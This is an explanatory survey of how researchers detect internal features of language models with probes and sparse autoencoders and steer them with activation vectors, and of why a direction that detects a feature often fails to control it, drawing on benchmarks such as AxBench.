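# Detecting and steering internal features of neural networks, and how each changes with model size

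## What it means to detect a feature and to steer one

A language model turns text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and passes them through a stack of layers, the last of which gives a probability for every possible next word. Researchers call the intermediate vectors activations. A researcher can often tell from the activations alone whether a sentence is in French, whether a statement is true or whether a request is harmful. A property that a network represents in this way is a feature. Detection means telling from a model's activations whether a feature is present. Steering means changing the model's behavior by changing its activations while it runs.

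A detector picks up whatever its labels track, so it is easy to misdescribe the feature it detects. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on sentences about a man born in San Francisco and a man born in Anthon, and found directions in the activations that separate known names from unknown ones. A name was labelled known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. The directions therefore track whether a place is familiar to the model, which is easy to confuse with whether the place is real. Anthon is a real small town in Iowa.

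### Features inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector called its embedding. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. The running total is the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Layers pass information to one another through the stream, which does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

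Layers communicate by adding vectors, which suggests the linear representation hypothesis: each feature corresponds to a direction in this space, and the further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Some models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, and finding a direction for one feature in one model is little evidence that other features or models will work the same way. Whether a feature appears linear also depends on how the researcher defines it. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black stones from white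 with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but they reached 99% when the labels were changed to "my stone" and "your stone".

The survey also distinguishes the claim that a linear classifier can measure a concept from the claim that adding a vector can modify it. Much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for the other.

A feature affects the output only through the components that use it. A circuit is a set of connected components that carries out an identifiable computation. Ferrando and colleagues found that when a prompt asks about a city, early attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) combine information from the name's tokens at its last token. Later heads extract facts from that token and move them to the position where the answer will appear. These heads attend more to the name when the model has learned facts about the city.

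### Tools for finding a feature and changing it

The simplest detector is a linear probe. For example, a researcher runs the model on sentences about familiar and unfamiliar places, stores the activation at the last token of each name, and fits a small classifier to the stored vectors. This doesn't change the model. A high score can mislead, so *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), a study of language models given geometric drawings as text, repeats its probes with shuffled labels and on a network with random weights, and adds a baseline that uses only the raw input. The raw-input baseline matters because simple features of the text can predict the label almost as well as a probe. In *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on average, against 0.940 for a linear probe, on a scale where 0.5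 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) makes word counting less effective by building its test sets from pairs of examples that differ only in the part that decides the label. In one pair, the true statement says a man served in the United States Army, and the false one says he served in the Marine Corps.

A difference-in-means vector requires no fitting. The researcher computes the average activation for familiar places and the average for unfamiliar places, then subtracts one from the other. The resulting vector can score a new activation or shift it. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes such contrasts as a common way to construct a steering vector.

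Both methods need somebody to name the feature and supply labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + c

Here c is a constant vector, and nearly all the coefficients a are zero for any given input. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has an encoder vector, which is used to compute its coefficient from the activation, and a decoder vector d, which is multiplied by that coefficient in the sum. Researchers label latents afterwards, by looking for the one that matches a concept. Ferrando and colleagues computed, for every latent, how often it was active on known names minus how often it was active on unknown ones. They did this separately for cities, films, songs and basketball players, and kept the latent whose lowest score across the four was highest.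 The highest-scoring latents were in the middle layers.

To steer, a researcher adds a vector to the residual stream. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) calls one simple method activation addition. The researcher runs the model on "Love" and on "Hate" and subtracts the second set of activations from the first at a chosen layer. They then multiply the difference by a coefficient, add the result to the activations of a new prompt at that layer, and let the remaining layers run. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

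The same operation works on features that track whether an entity is familiar. When Ferrando and colleagues added the "unknown" decoder vector while asking the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 100 questions about unknown entities, the model declined to answer almost every one. The vector also made it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" vector made the model invent facts about a made-up player, but over the whole test set this vector lowered refusals only slightly. The two latents were picked by the same detection score but differed a good deal in how much they changed the model's behavior.

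Ablation takes something away. To ablate a direction, a researcher subtracts from each activation the part that lies along it:

h ← h − (h·v)v, for v of length 1

If a behaviour disappears afterwards, it depended on that direction. A weight edit instead changes the model's parameters, so it lasts. Ferrando and colleagues edited every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the "unknown" direction, and the model refused far less often. Other weight edits target a single fact, such as which country a city belongs to.

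### The two operations as formulas

Let h be the residual stream at some layer and token. A linear detector computes a score:

s(h) = w·h + b

The dot product w·h measures how far h extends along w, and b shifts the score so that zero falls between the two classes. A probe often passes s through a sigmoid function to turn it into a probability. Steering replaces the activation:

h ← h + αv

The vector v is the direction of the push and α is its strength.

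A researcher picks w so that the score separates labelled examples, and v so that it changes the output of the layers above the point of intervention. The same vector may not do both, since those layers may not use the direction that best separates the examples. An SAE has separate vectors, with the encoder vector for w and the decoder vector for v. Other methods use a single vector. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, does so deliberately, steering along the probe's own direction to test whether a direction that detects a feature well also steers it well. Detection and steering can also differ in procedure. In Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), *Aggregate and conquer*, the detector measures the activations along learned directions in every layer and feeds all the measurements to one final classifier, while steering adds a vector to every layer at every token.

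Adding αv to h changes the detector's score by α(w·v), whatever the rest of the network does. If v equals w, the score at that point rises with α even when the model's answer stays the same. Researchers therefore have to measure behaviour separately to know whether steering has worked, and it is a common mistake to treat a rising probe score as evidence that it has.

### How researchers score each operation

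Researchers usually measure detection by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. They compute it on held-out examples, which were not used to fit the detector. When AUROC is close to 1, even a large proportional reduction in error changes it only slightly, so Wu and Wei report 1 − AUROC, which they call probe error.

AUROC does not depend on how common a feature is. Most features are rare in ordinary text, so a detector with a high AUROC may still produce many false positives. Wu and colleagues checked this with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that are correct with the share of positives found. At one layer of the smaller Gemma 2 model, the linear probe's F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.68 when positives went from half of the examples to about 1%. Scores also depend on the choice of negatives. Wu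 and colleagues' test set includes texts that use a related word in another sense, and a fair test of a place-name detector would need invented towns that sound like real ones.

Steering has no single agreed measure, because a push can succeed in one respect and fail in another. Researchers look at four things.

The most obvious measure of steering is the size of the behaviour change. This can be a rate, such as refusals per hundred questions, or a finer measure. Xun measures how far the model's score for the designated answer exceeds its score for the best alternative. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, count how often the intended topic appears in the output and track the probability of related words, which can shift before the text changes.

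A steering effect is specific if it depends on the chosen direction. Any large enough push will disturb a model, so the fair comparison is with pushes of the same length in random directions. Xun subtracts the average effect of these random pushes, divides by the standard deviation of their effects, and treats any result within two standard deviations as no effect.

Steering has a side effect when it changes behaviour that the researcher meant to leave alone. Turner and colleagues checked that the wedding vector did not make GPT-2-XL worse at predicting sentences unrelated to weddings.

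A steered output is coherent if it still makes sense and still answers the prompt. Coherence tends to fail when α is large. In AxBench, another language model gives each steered response three grades from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. A fluent reply that is full of the concept but doesn't answer the question gets 2 for concept, 2 for fluency and 0 for relevance, so its overall score is 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33.

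All four depend on α, and raw values of α are hard to compare between models. Beaglehole and colleagues note that theirs vary with both the concept and the model. The experiments on known and unknown names used coefficients of 400 to 550, about twice the norm, or length, of the residual stream at the layers in question. This is a large intervention, and stating it relative to the norm makes it easier to compare with others. Bhalla and colleagues solve the same problem by measuring how far the intervention moves the activation, after normalisation.

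### Four meanings of "threshold"

People who ask when a feature becomes detectable or steerable are asking about a threshold, and the word covers four quantities:

- Detection size: the smallest model in which a probe with ample labels reaches a stated AUROC on held-out examples.
- Label requirement: the number of labelled examples that a probe needs to reach a stated AUROC in a given model.
- Intervention size: the smallest model in which an intervention changes behaviour by more than random pushes of equal length do.
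- Minimum strength: the smallest α, as a fraction of the norm of the residual stream, that changes a given model's behaviour by a stated amount.

The model size needed to detect a feature is almost meaningless unless the required AUROC is also stated. Wu and Wei trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in seven Qwen2.5 models and found that the error falls smoothly with model size, with no jump at which truth suddenly becomes detectable. On their fitted curve, an AUROC of 0.85 requires a model of about 1 billion parameters and 0.90 requires about 6 billion. Reaching 0.95 requires more than 100 billion, an extrapolation beyond the largest model they tested.

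Comparing label requirements takes the same care. Wu and Wei report how many labels a probe needs to get halfway from chance to the lowest error its model allows. The count is 8,200 for the model with half a billion parameters and 240 for the one with 72 billion. These counts understate the gap between the two models, because the larger model's lowest error is lower and its probe is therefore a better detector at the halfway point. By their fit, the AUROC there is about 0.72 for the larger model and 0.66 for the smaller one.

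In steering, intervention size and minimum strength are easy to confuse. Suppose a researcher adds the "unknown" vector to a small model at one fixed strength and nothing happens. The model may be too small for the direction to have any influence, or the strength may have been too low, and only testing a range of strengths can distinguish the two explanations. A success at one strength doesn't establish the minimum either. Ferrando and colleagues chose their coefficient because it worked well on a validation set, so twice the norm is an upper bound on what Gemma 2 needed. There may also be no single intervention size, since an effect can appear in one model and be absent from a larger one.

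As models grow, the number of labels needed to detect a feature and the strength of the push needed to steer it may or may not change together. If both decreased, progress in detection would carry over to control. If only the number of labels decreased, models might become transparent to their overseers long before anyone can steer them, which Xun describes as a safety concern.

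## Why the direction that detects a feature may not control it

If a probe detects a feature almost perfectly, it seems natural to steer with the probe's own weight vector. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) presents this as part of the linear representation hypothesis: the direction that represents a concept serves for both detection and manipulation. Spelled out, the inference has four premises:

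1. The probe scores well on held-out examples, so the activations contain information about the feature.
2. The model uses this information when it produces the behaviour.
3. The probe's weight vector points in the direction along which the model writes the feature.
4. Later layers respond to a push along that vector as they would respond to the feature itself.

All four premises may be true for some features. But a high probe score supports only the claim that the information is present, and even that needs checking. The other three premises concern the rest of the network, which isn't used to fit the probe. The argument depends mostly on the last premise, which people tend to believe because they have already accepted the two before it.

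### A two-dimensional example

Take a residual stream with only two coordinates:

h = (s + n, n)

Here s is the feature, equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent, and n is an unrelated signal that varies much more, say with a standard deviation of 5. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives the same example for brain recordings. One sensor picks up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and another picks up the heartbeat alone.

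The best detector is w = (1, −1). It recovers the feature exactly, because (s + n) − n = s, so its AUROC is 1. The second coordinate contains no information about s, but the detector weights it as heavily as the first to cancel n.

The model writes the feature along a different direction. When s goes from 0 to 1, the activation moves by (1, 0). This direction is close to useless as a detector because variation in n hides the change in s. If n is normally distributed, the AUROC is about 0.56.

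Which of the two vectors steers the model depends on what the later layers read. Suppose the output is r·h for some vector r. Adding αv to the activation then changes the output by α(r·v):

| What later layers read | Effect of adding α(1, 0) | Effect of adding α(1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Second coordinate only, r = (0, 1) | none | −α |
| First coordinate only, r = (1, 0) | +α | +α |
| The difference, r = (1, −1) | +α | +2α |

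If later layers read only the second coordinate, the feature is perfectly detectable but has no influence on the output. Adding the direction the model writes does nothing. Adding the detector pushes the output the wrong way, which a researcher could easily mistake for evidence that the model uses the feature. If later layers read the difference between the two coordinates, both vectors work, and the detector works better.

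Even then, adding (1, −1) has a side effect, because it produces the activation the model would have had if s were 2 higher and n were 1 lower. If n tracks how formal the text is, steering with the detector will also change the formality wherever a component reads n.

In this example the detector lies 45° from the direction that the model writes, but the angle can be much larger. If h = (s + kn, n), the vector (1, −k) still recovers s exactly, and for k = 10 the angle is 84°. So a perfect detector can be nearly perpendicular to the direction that the model writes if an unrelated signal is much stronger in the first coordinate than in the second.

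### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues call a vector that extracts a signal from data a filter, and a vector that describes how the signal appears in the data a pattern. Their general result converts one into the other. For a single filter w, the pattern is

a ∝ Σw

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. Put differently, each entry of the pattern is the covariance between one coordinate and the detector's output. In the example above, Σ(1, −1) is proportional to (1, 0) as long as s and n are uncorrelated, so the formula recovers the direction that the model writes. Filter and pattern are the same vector when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances. This hardly ever happens in brain recordings, and nothing in a transformer's training guarantees it for the residual stream.

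The difference can be large. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 sensors each and compared the fitted weights with the true pattern. The weights of an ordinary logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. Two kinds of regularisation, which penalise large weights, raised this to 0.65 and 0.76. Converting the same weights into patterns gave correlations of at least 0.96.

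The difference between two class means is already a pattern. In the two-dimensional example, the average activations with and without the feature differ by (1, 0), because n averages out. This is a reason to steer with the difference in means rather than with probe weights, but the evidence is mixed. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared several kinds of direction on 29 grammatical tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and scored each direction by how far it shifted the log-odds towards the other answer. In the largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, the difference in means scored 2.91, and a linear probe, which is a filter, scored slightly higher at 3.42. Linear discriminant analysis, which turns the difference in means into a filter by multiplying it by the inverse covariance, scored 0.27, but there were only 400 training examples per task, too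 few to estimate a covariance matrix in thousands of dimensions.

A pattern also has a limit that more data cannot remove, because it describes how the feature enters the activations but not what later layers do with it. If those layers read only the second coordinate, adding the correct pattern has no effect. Haufe and colleagues make a similar point about optogenetics, in which researchers control brain activity with light and measure what the animal does. To interpret such an experiment, researchers need a model of the behaviour, and a model of the recordings is not enough. The same applies to steering, which changes a network's activations and measures the effect on its output.

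### The causal inner product

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) set out to unite measurement and intervention. They work with the network's final activation, λ, because its effect on the output is clear. The probability of a word y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), where γ(y) is the word's own vector, called its unembedding.

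They define a concept by pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as king and queen or man and woman. If γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and the differences for the other pairs all point the same way, the shared direction, γ̄, measures the concept. The dot product λ·γ̄ gives the log-odds of the female word over its male counterpart, up to a scale factor that depends on the pair. γ̄ has one advantage over a trained probe. If French text were mostly about men, a probe for French would partly detect men, but a direction built from pairs of translated words would not.

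A good steering vector λ̄ has to meet two conditions. It must raise the odds of "queen" over "king", and it must leave alone every concept that can vary independently, such as whether the word is English or French. In symbols, for the target concept W and any independent concept Z:

λ̄_W·γ̄_W > 0 and λ̄_W·γ̄_Z = 0

The measuring direction γ̄_W automatically meets the first condition, but it generally fails the second because the directions for gender and language need not be perpendicular.

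Their solution is to change what counts as perpendicular. Training does not settle this. If one multiplies every word vector by an invertible matrix A and every final activation by the inverse transpose of A, all the output probabilities stay the same while the angles between word vectors change. So the ordinary dot product has no special claim to be the right way of comparing concepts. Park, Choe and Veitch instead define a causal inner product as one under which independent concepts are perpendicular. They prove that any such inner product maps the measuring direction of each concept to its steering direction. With their estimate of it, the conversion in the original coordinates is

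λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄

with the covariance taken over the whole vocabulary. The theorem therefore unites the two directions by supplying a conversion between them. It does not license adding the measuring direction itself. It also differs from the conversion for filters and patterns, which uses the covariance of the activations and so recovers how a feature enters them. This one uses the vectors with which the model reads its final activation.

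In LLaMA-2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, 26 of the 27 concepts tested had a shared direction. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. For the prompt "Long live the", the most likely next word was "king". Adding the converted gender vector at a strength of 0.2 made "queen" the most likely and moved "king" to fifth. It did not change the odds of "King" over "king", so it did not affect capitalisation.

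*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the observed perpendicularity appears practically everywhere, even between directions that should not be perpendicular. If so, it is weak evidence that the inner product captures anything about meaning. The steering experiments are less open to this objection because they measure the model's output. But they mostly measure the relative odds of chosen words, and the odds of "queen" over "king" can rise while most of the probability goes to a third word.

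That second criticism comes from a group that includes all three original authors. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) look at the whole output distribution instead. They added a probe's vector to the final activation of Gemma 3 4B to turn verbs such as "maintain" into "maintains". The change eventually succeeded, but at intermediate strengths much of the probability went to the unrelated word "to". They call adding a probe to an activation a type mismatch, because a probe is a function that turns an activation into a number. Its weights therefore belong to a different space from the activation, and the two spaces coincide only if the geometry is Euclidean.

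Their alternative, dual steering, moves the activation in small steps Δλ, each of which solves

Cov(γ | λ) Δλ = εβ

where β is the probe's vector and ε is a small number. This resembles the 2023 formula, except that the covariance weights each word by its current probability and so changes with the context. Park, Nief and colleagues prove that dual steering reaches a given probe score with the smallest possible change to the output distribution, as measured by KL divergence. If the probe is also accurate everywhere, including on activations unlike those it was trained on, the method disturbs unrelated concepts as little as possible. They admit that this is a stringent requirement. In their tests ordinary steering and dual steering both reached the target concept, and dual steering disturbed the rest of the distribution less.

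Both papers analyze only the final layer. Most steering happens in the middle of the network, where many nonlinear components lie between the intervention and the output. Nobody has a formula for which directions those components respond to, so finding out whether a model uses a feature there requires an experiment.

### Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe may learn a feature from its training labels rather than find it in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) built a test for this, which comes before the question of whether the model uses the feature, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to label words with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from an early language model called ELMo. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition.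 A probe can only do well on the control task by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network probe could have got most of its score by memorising. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second, at 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second was more selective by 5.4 points.

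*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are not much like language. In a control task, the word "love" must always be a noun or always a verb, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. A more recent version designs the control around a specific shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes still beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

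A selective probe shows that the activations contain the information. To find out whether the model uses it, a researcher can remove it and see whether the model's predictions change. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property, projected the activations to remove the probe's directions, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label, then checked how well BERT's output layer could still predict words. As a control, they ran the same check after removing an equal number of random directions instead.

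| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing part-of-speech information harms the model's performance a great deal. Removing information about phrase boundaries does no harm, even though a probe detects them with about 59% accuracy, far better than guessing. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage done by removal, though six properties are too few to conclude much.

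Interpreting such results requires the random control. Removing grammatical dependencies, another of the six, cut BERT's word prediction accuracy to 7.1%, but the procedure deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random ones cut accuracy to 12.3%. The drop to 7.1% therefore does not by itself show that BERT depends on grammatical dependencies.

A model may also still use a feature when an intervention on it gives a null result. Elazar and colleagues intervened after BERT's last layer, and they suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries. Their method removes only what a linear probe can find, so a nonlinear component could still recover the rest. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. BERT may therefore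 make slight use of the feature.

Subspace patching tests a direction by swapping information instead of deleting it. A researcher runs the model on two inputs and replaces the part of one activation that lies along the direction with the corresponding part of the other. If the answer changes to match the other input, this suggests that the direction carries the feature, but the result can be badly misleading. Suppose the activation is (s, 0), where s is the value of the feature, and later layers read only the second coordinate, which is zero on every ordinary input. Patching along the diagonal from an input with s = 1 into an input with s = 0 moves the activation from (0, 0) to (½, ½), and the output changes by ½.

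On ordinary inputs, the feature doesn't affect the output. Patching makes the diagonal direction appear to carry the feature to the output because it activates a dormant coordinate. Patching the whole activation would have exposed the mistake, because moving from (0, 0) to (1, 0) doesn't change the output. Worse, the diagonal has the largest effect of any direction in this space, so an automatic search for the most effective direction will select it.

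Arora and colleagues tested distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to maximise the probability of the swapped answer. It scored 9.95 in their largest model, far above the probe's 3.42. But the method is flexible enough to make a model produce arbitrary answers unrelated to the input. When they adjusted for this with a control task modelled on Hewitt and Liang's, the method's score fell to 2.48, below the probe's adjusted score of 3.79.

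### A perfect detector of invented names

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested the inference from detection to control on one behaviour. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters 50 questions about real things and 50 about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia. The model usually makes up an answer when the thing is invented. Yet a linear probe separated the two groups of questions with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 of 26 onwards, and so did a single attention head.

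It is less clear what the probe detected. The length of the name's embedding, which is available before any layer runs, already gave 83% accuracy, so part of the signal is in the tokens themselves. The attention head also separated obscure real places from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. This fits Ferrando and colleagues' finding that such directions track familiarity rather than existence.

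Steering worked much less well than detection. The difference in means between invented and real names also detected invented names perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often and fabricate more. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, this vector is the pattern, the direction in which the activations shift when a name is invented, so even the pattern pushed the output the wrong way. Galeone and colleagues also found an SAE latent that was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to fifty times had no effect on refusals.

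A second detection vector comes from the model's output vocabulary. It is the average unembedding of cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", minus the average for confident ones, such as "The" and "Paris". Adding this vector at six late layers reduced made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%, with no refusals of real questions. This is only partial control, but much more than the title suggests.

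The paper's main measurement is the cosine between this vector and a refusal vector built in the same way from words such as "No" and "cannot". A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The cosine was 0.12, an angle of 83°. For the difference in means, it was −0.06. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02. The cosine for the vocabulary vectors stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and in Gemma it was the same before and after instruction tuning. Galeone and colleagues conclude that this small positive value is a stable sign of the gap between detecting a feature and controlling it.

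A simpler explanation for most of the 0.12 cosine is that the two word lists overlap. "I" is on the promoted side of both vectors and "The" is on the opposed side of both, while "It" is promoted in one and opposed in the other. If all the word vectors had the same length and every pair were equally similar, this overlap alone would produce a cosine of 0.11. The researchers used the same lists in every model, so agreement between models doesn't rule this out. The cosine is also in doubt because, as Park, Choe and Veitch argue, a cosine between word vectors can change under a transformation that leaves every output probability the same. The two vectors are still not aligned, but we can learn little about how the model works from the 0.12.

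By contrast, one vector both detected and controlled another behaviour in the paper. When asked for JSON, a data format that begins with a curly bracket, Gemma always wrapped it in the marks that set off a block of code. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the unembedding of the code marks from that of the opening bracket. The resulting vector distinguished wrapped from unwrapped output, and adding it removed the wrapping on all 32 test questions. None of 100 random directions had any effect. The detecting and controlling directions align perfectly here because they are the same vector. A second detector for the same behaviour, built from activations, was almost perpendicular to it.

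They then tried to repair steering for invented names by rotating the detection vector 15° towards the refusal vector. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% on 30 obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% on 30 subtler fakes, such as a question about who signed the Treaty of Valmora. The model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions. With just 30 questions, the true refusal rate for the subtler fakes could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%, which is still well above the original 13%.

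The intervention works, but it is unclear whether the rotation is the reason. Those figures compare the rotated vector with no steering, and the unrotated vector was not tested on the hard questions. The two vectors were compared only on 20 easier fakes, where the model refused 60% without steering, 85% with the unrotated detection vector and 90% with the rotated one. The last two results differ by a single question, and every other angle, up to 90°, gave between 80 and 90%.

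Galeone and colleagues found that the cosine between a detector built from activations and the steering vector does not predict which behaviours the detector can steer. The cosine was close to chance both for the JSON format, which is easy to steer, and for invented names, which are not. There is also no single detection direction to compare with the steering vector, because their two detectors of invented names had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other. Llama 3.2 1B, with a cosine of 0.20, refused every question about an invented name without any steering.

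The two behaviours did differ in whether the vector that steers the behaviour also detects it. The vector for the JSON format detects it with an AUROC near 1, but the refusal vector for invented names reaches only about 0.7. Two behaviours are too few to establish a rule, and the check requires a vector that already steers, so it doesn't help someone who has only a detector.

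## What happens when detection and steering are tested on the same concepts

Invented names and JSON formatting show that a good detector may or may not steer. Finding out which outcome is more common requires scoring every method on both tasks across hundreds of concepts, as Wu and colleagues did in AxBench. They tested two layers in each of two Gemma 2 chat models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and drew 500 concepts for each layer from the descriptions of SAE latents. They trained the methods that need labels on 144 examples per concept.

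To score steering, they gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept and tried 14 strengths. Half of the instructions served to pick the best strength and the other half gave the score, so a low score is unlikely to come from one badly chosen strength. These are the averages over all four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
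| ReFT-r1, one vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The linear probe is nearly the best detector in the table but nearly the worst at steering. Even an SAE latent chosen by its description steers better, though it is a far worse detector. Across nine methods, including two not in the table, the rank correlation between detection and steering scores is 0.33, which is hard to distinguish from zero with so few methods.

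Prompting steers best by a wide margin. Several kinds of fine-tuning come next, with steering scores between 0.615 and 0.741. Prompting's detection score comes from asking a separate language model whether a passage contains the concept, so its detection and steering scores describe different operations.

The two SAE rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the choice of latent. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the latent with the highest AUROC, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse.

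The most encouraging result comes from ReFT-r1, which learns a single vector by combining the training objectives of a probe and a steering vector. It detects concepts about as well as the probe and steers more than five times as well. So one direction can often do both reasonably well, but training for detection alone doesn't find it.

The bottom row is a reason not to take the scores too literally. Wu and colleagues trained the supervised steering vector only to make text about the concept more probable, yet it steered worst of all. The way they scaled or applied the vector may have lowered its score, and a similar problem may have lowered the probe's score to a lesser degree.

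### Whether later work has overtaken AxBench

The finding that has aged worst is prompting's lead over every kind of steering. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured what a prompt does inside a model by subtracting the activations without the prompt from the activations with it. A prompt shifts some tokens a great deal and hardly affects others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They therefore let the strength vary from token to token:

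h ← h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

In this method, the detector w sets how strongly to steer at each token, and the steering vector v sets the direction. Both were trained, along with b, to imitate the effect of successful prompts. The method outperformed earlier steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports even higher scores on the smaller Gemma model, with 0.867 for a trained module called a shift adapter and 0.914 for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weight matrices. In the original benchmark, prompting reached at most 0.731 on that model, but LoRA scored only about 0.64. Much of the increase must therefore come from differences in training or tuning, and we can't conclude from these numbers that a shift adapter beats prompting. The comparison between LoRA and the shift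 adapter is safer. LoRA steered slightly better and its activations also separated the concept from its negatives better, so in this case better steering came with better detection.

The finding that probes make poor steering vectors has held up much better. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three chat models from different families. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best probe was not the best steering direction, and directions closer to the difference in means steered better. This is expected if a probe is a filter and the difference in means is a pattern.

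They couldn't identify the ideal steering direction, though. For sentiment, a direction between the probe and the difference in means steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the difference in means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when they used matched texts for probing and steering. After a linear mapping between models, a probe kept 81 to 91% of its above-chance performance, while the difference in means kept a smaller share of its steering effect in 11 of 12 pairs.

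Restricting the directions a probe can use partly fixes its poor steering. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) describes a method that first identifies the directions with the largest downstream effect for a given concept and layer, then trains a probe on only those directions. Median accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but steering improved substantially, particularly in early and middle layers. Ordinary probes apparently get their last few points of accuracy from directions that later layers barely respond to. Using those directions improves detection but makes the probe a much worse steering vector.

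### Choosing SAE latents by their effect on the output

Researchers usually decide what an SAE latent represents by reading the text that activates it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that this is the wrong way to choose a latent for steering, and propose two scores that separate what activates a latent from how it affects the model's output.

Both scores start from the latent's decoder vector. They project it onto the model's vocabulary and list the 20 tokens that it promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the latent while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and find the token on the list that the model now ranks highest. If that token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, they compute

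P = (1 − r/V) · p

The output score is P with the latent amplified minus P without it. Computing it takes only one extra run of the model and no labelled examples of the concept.

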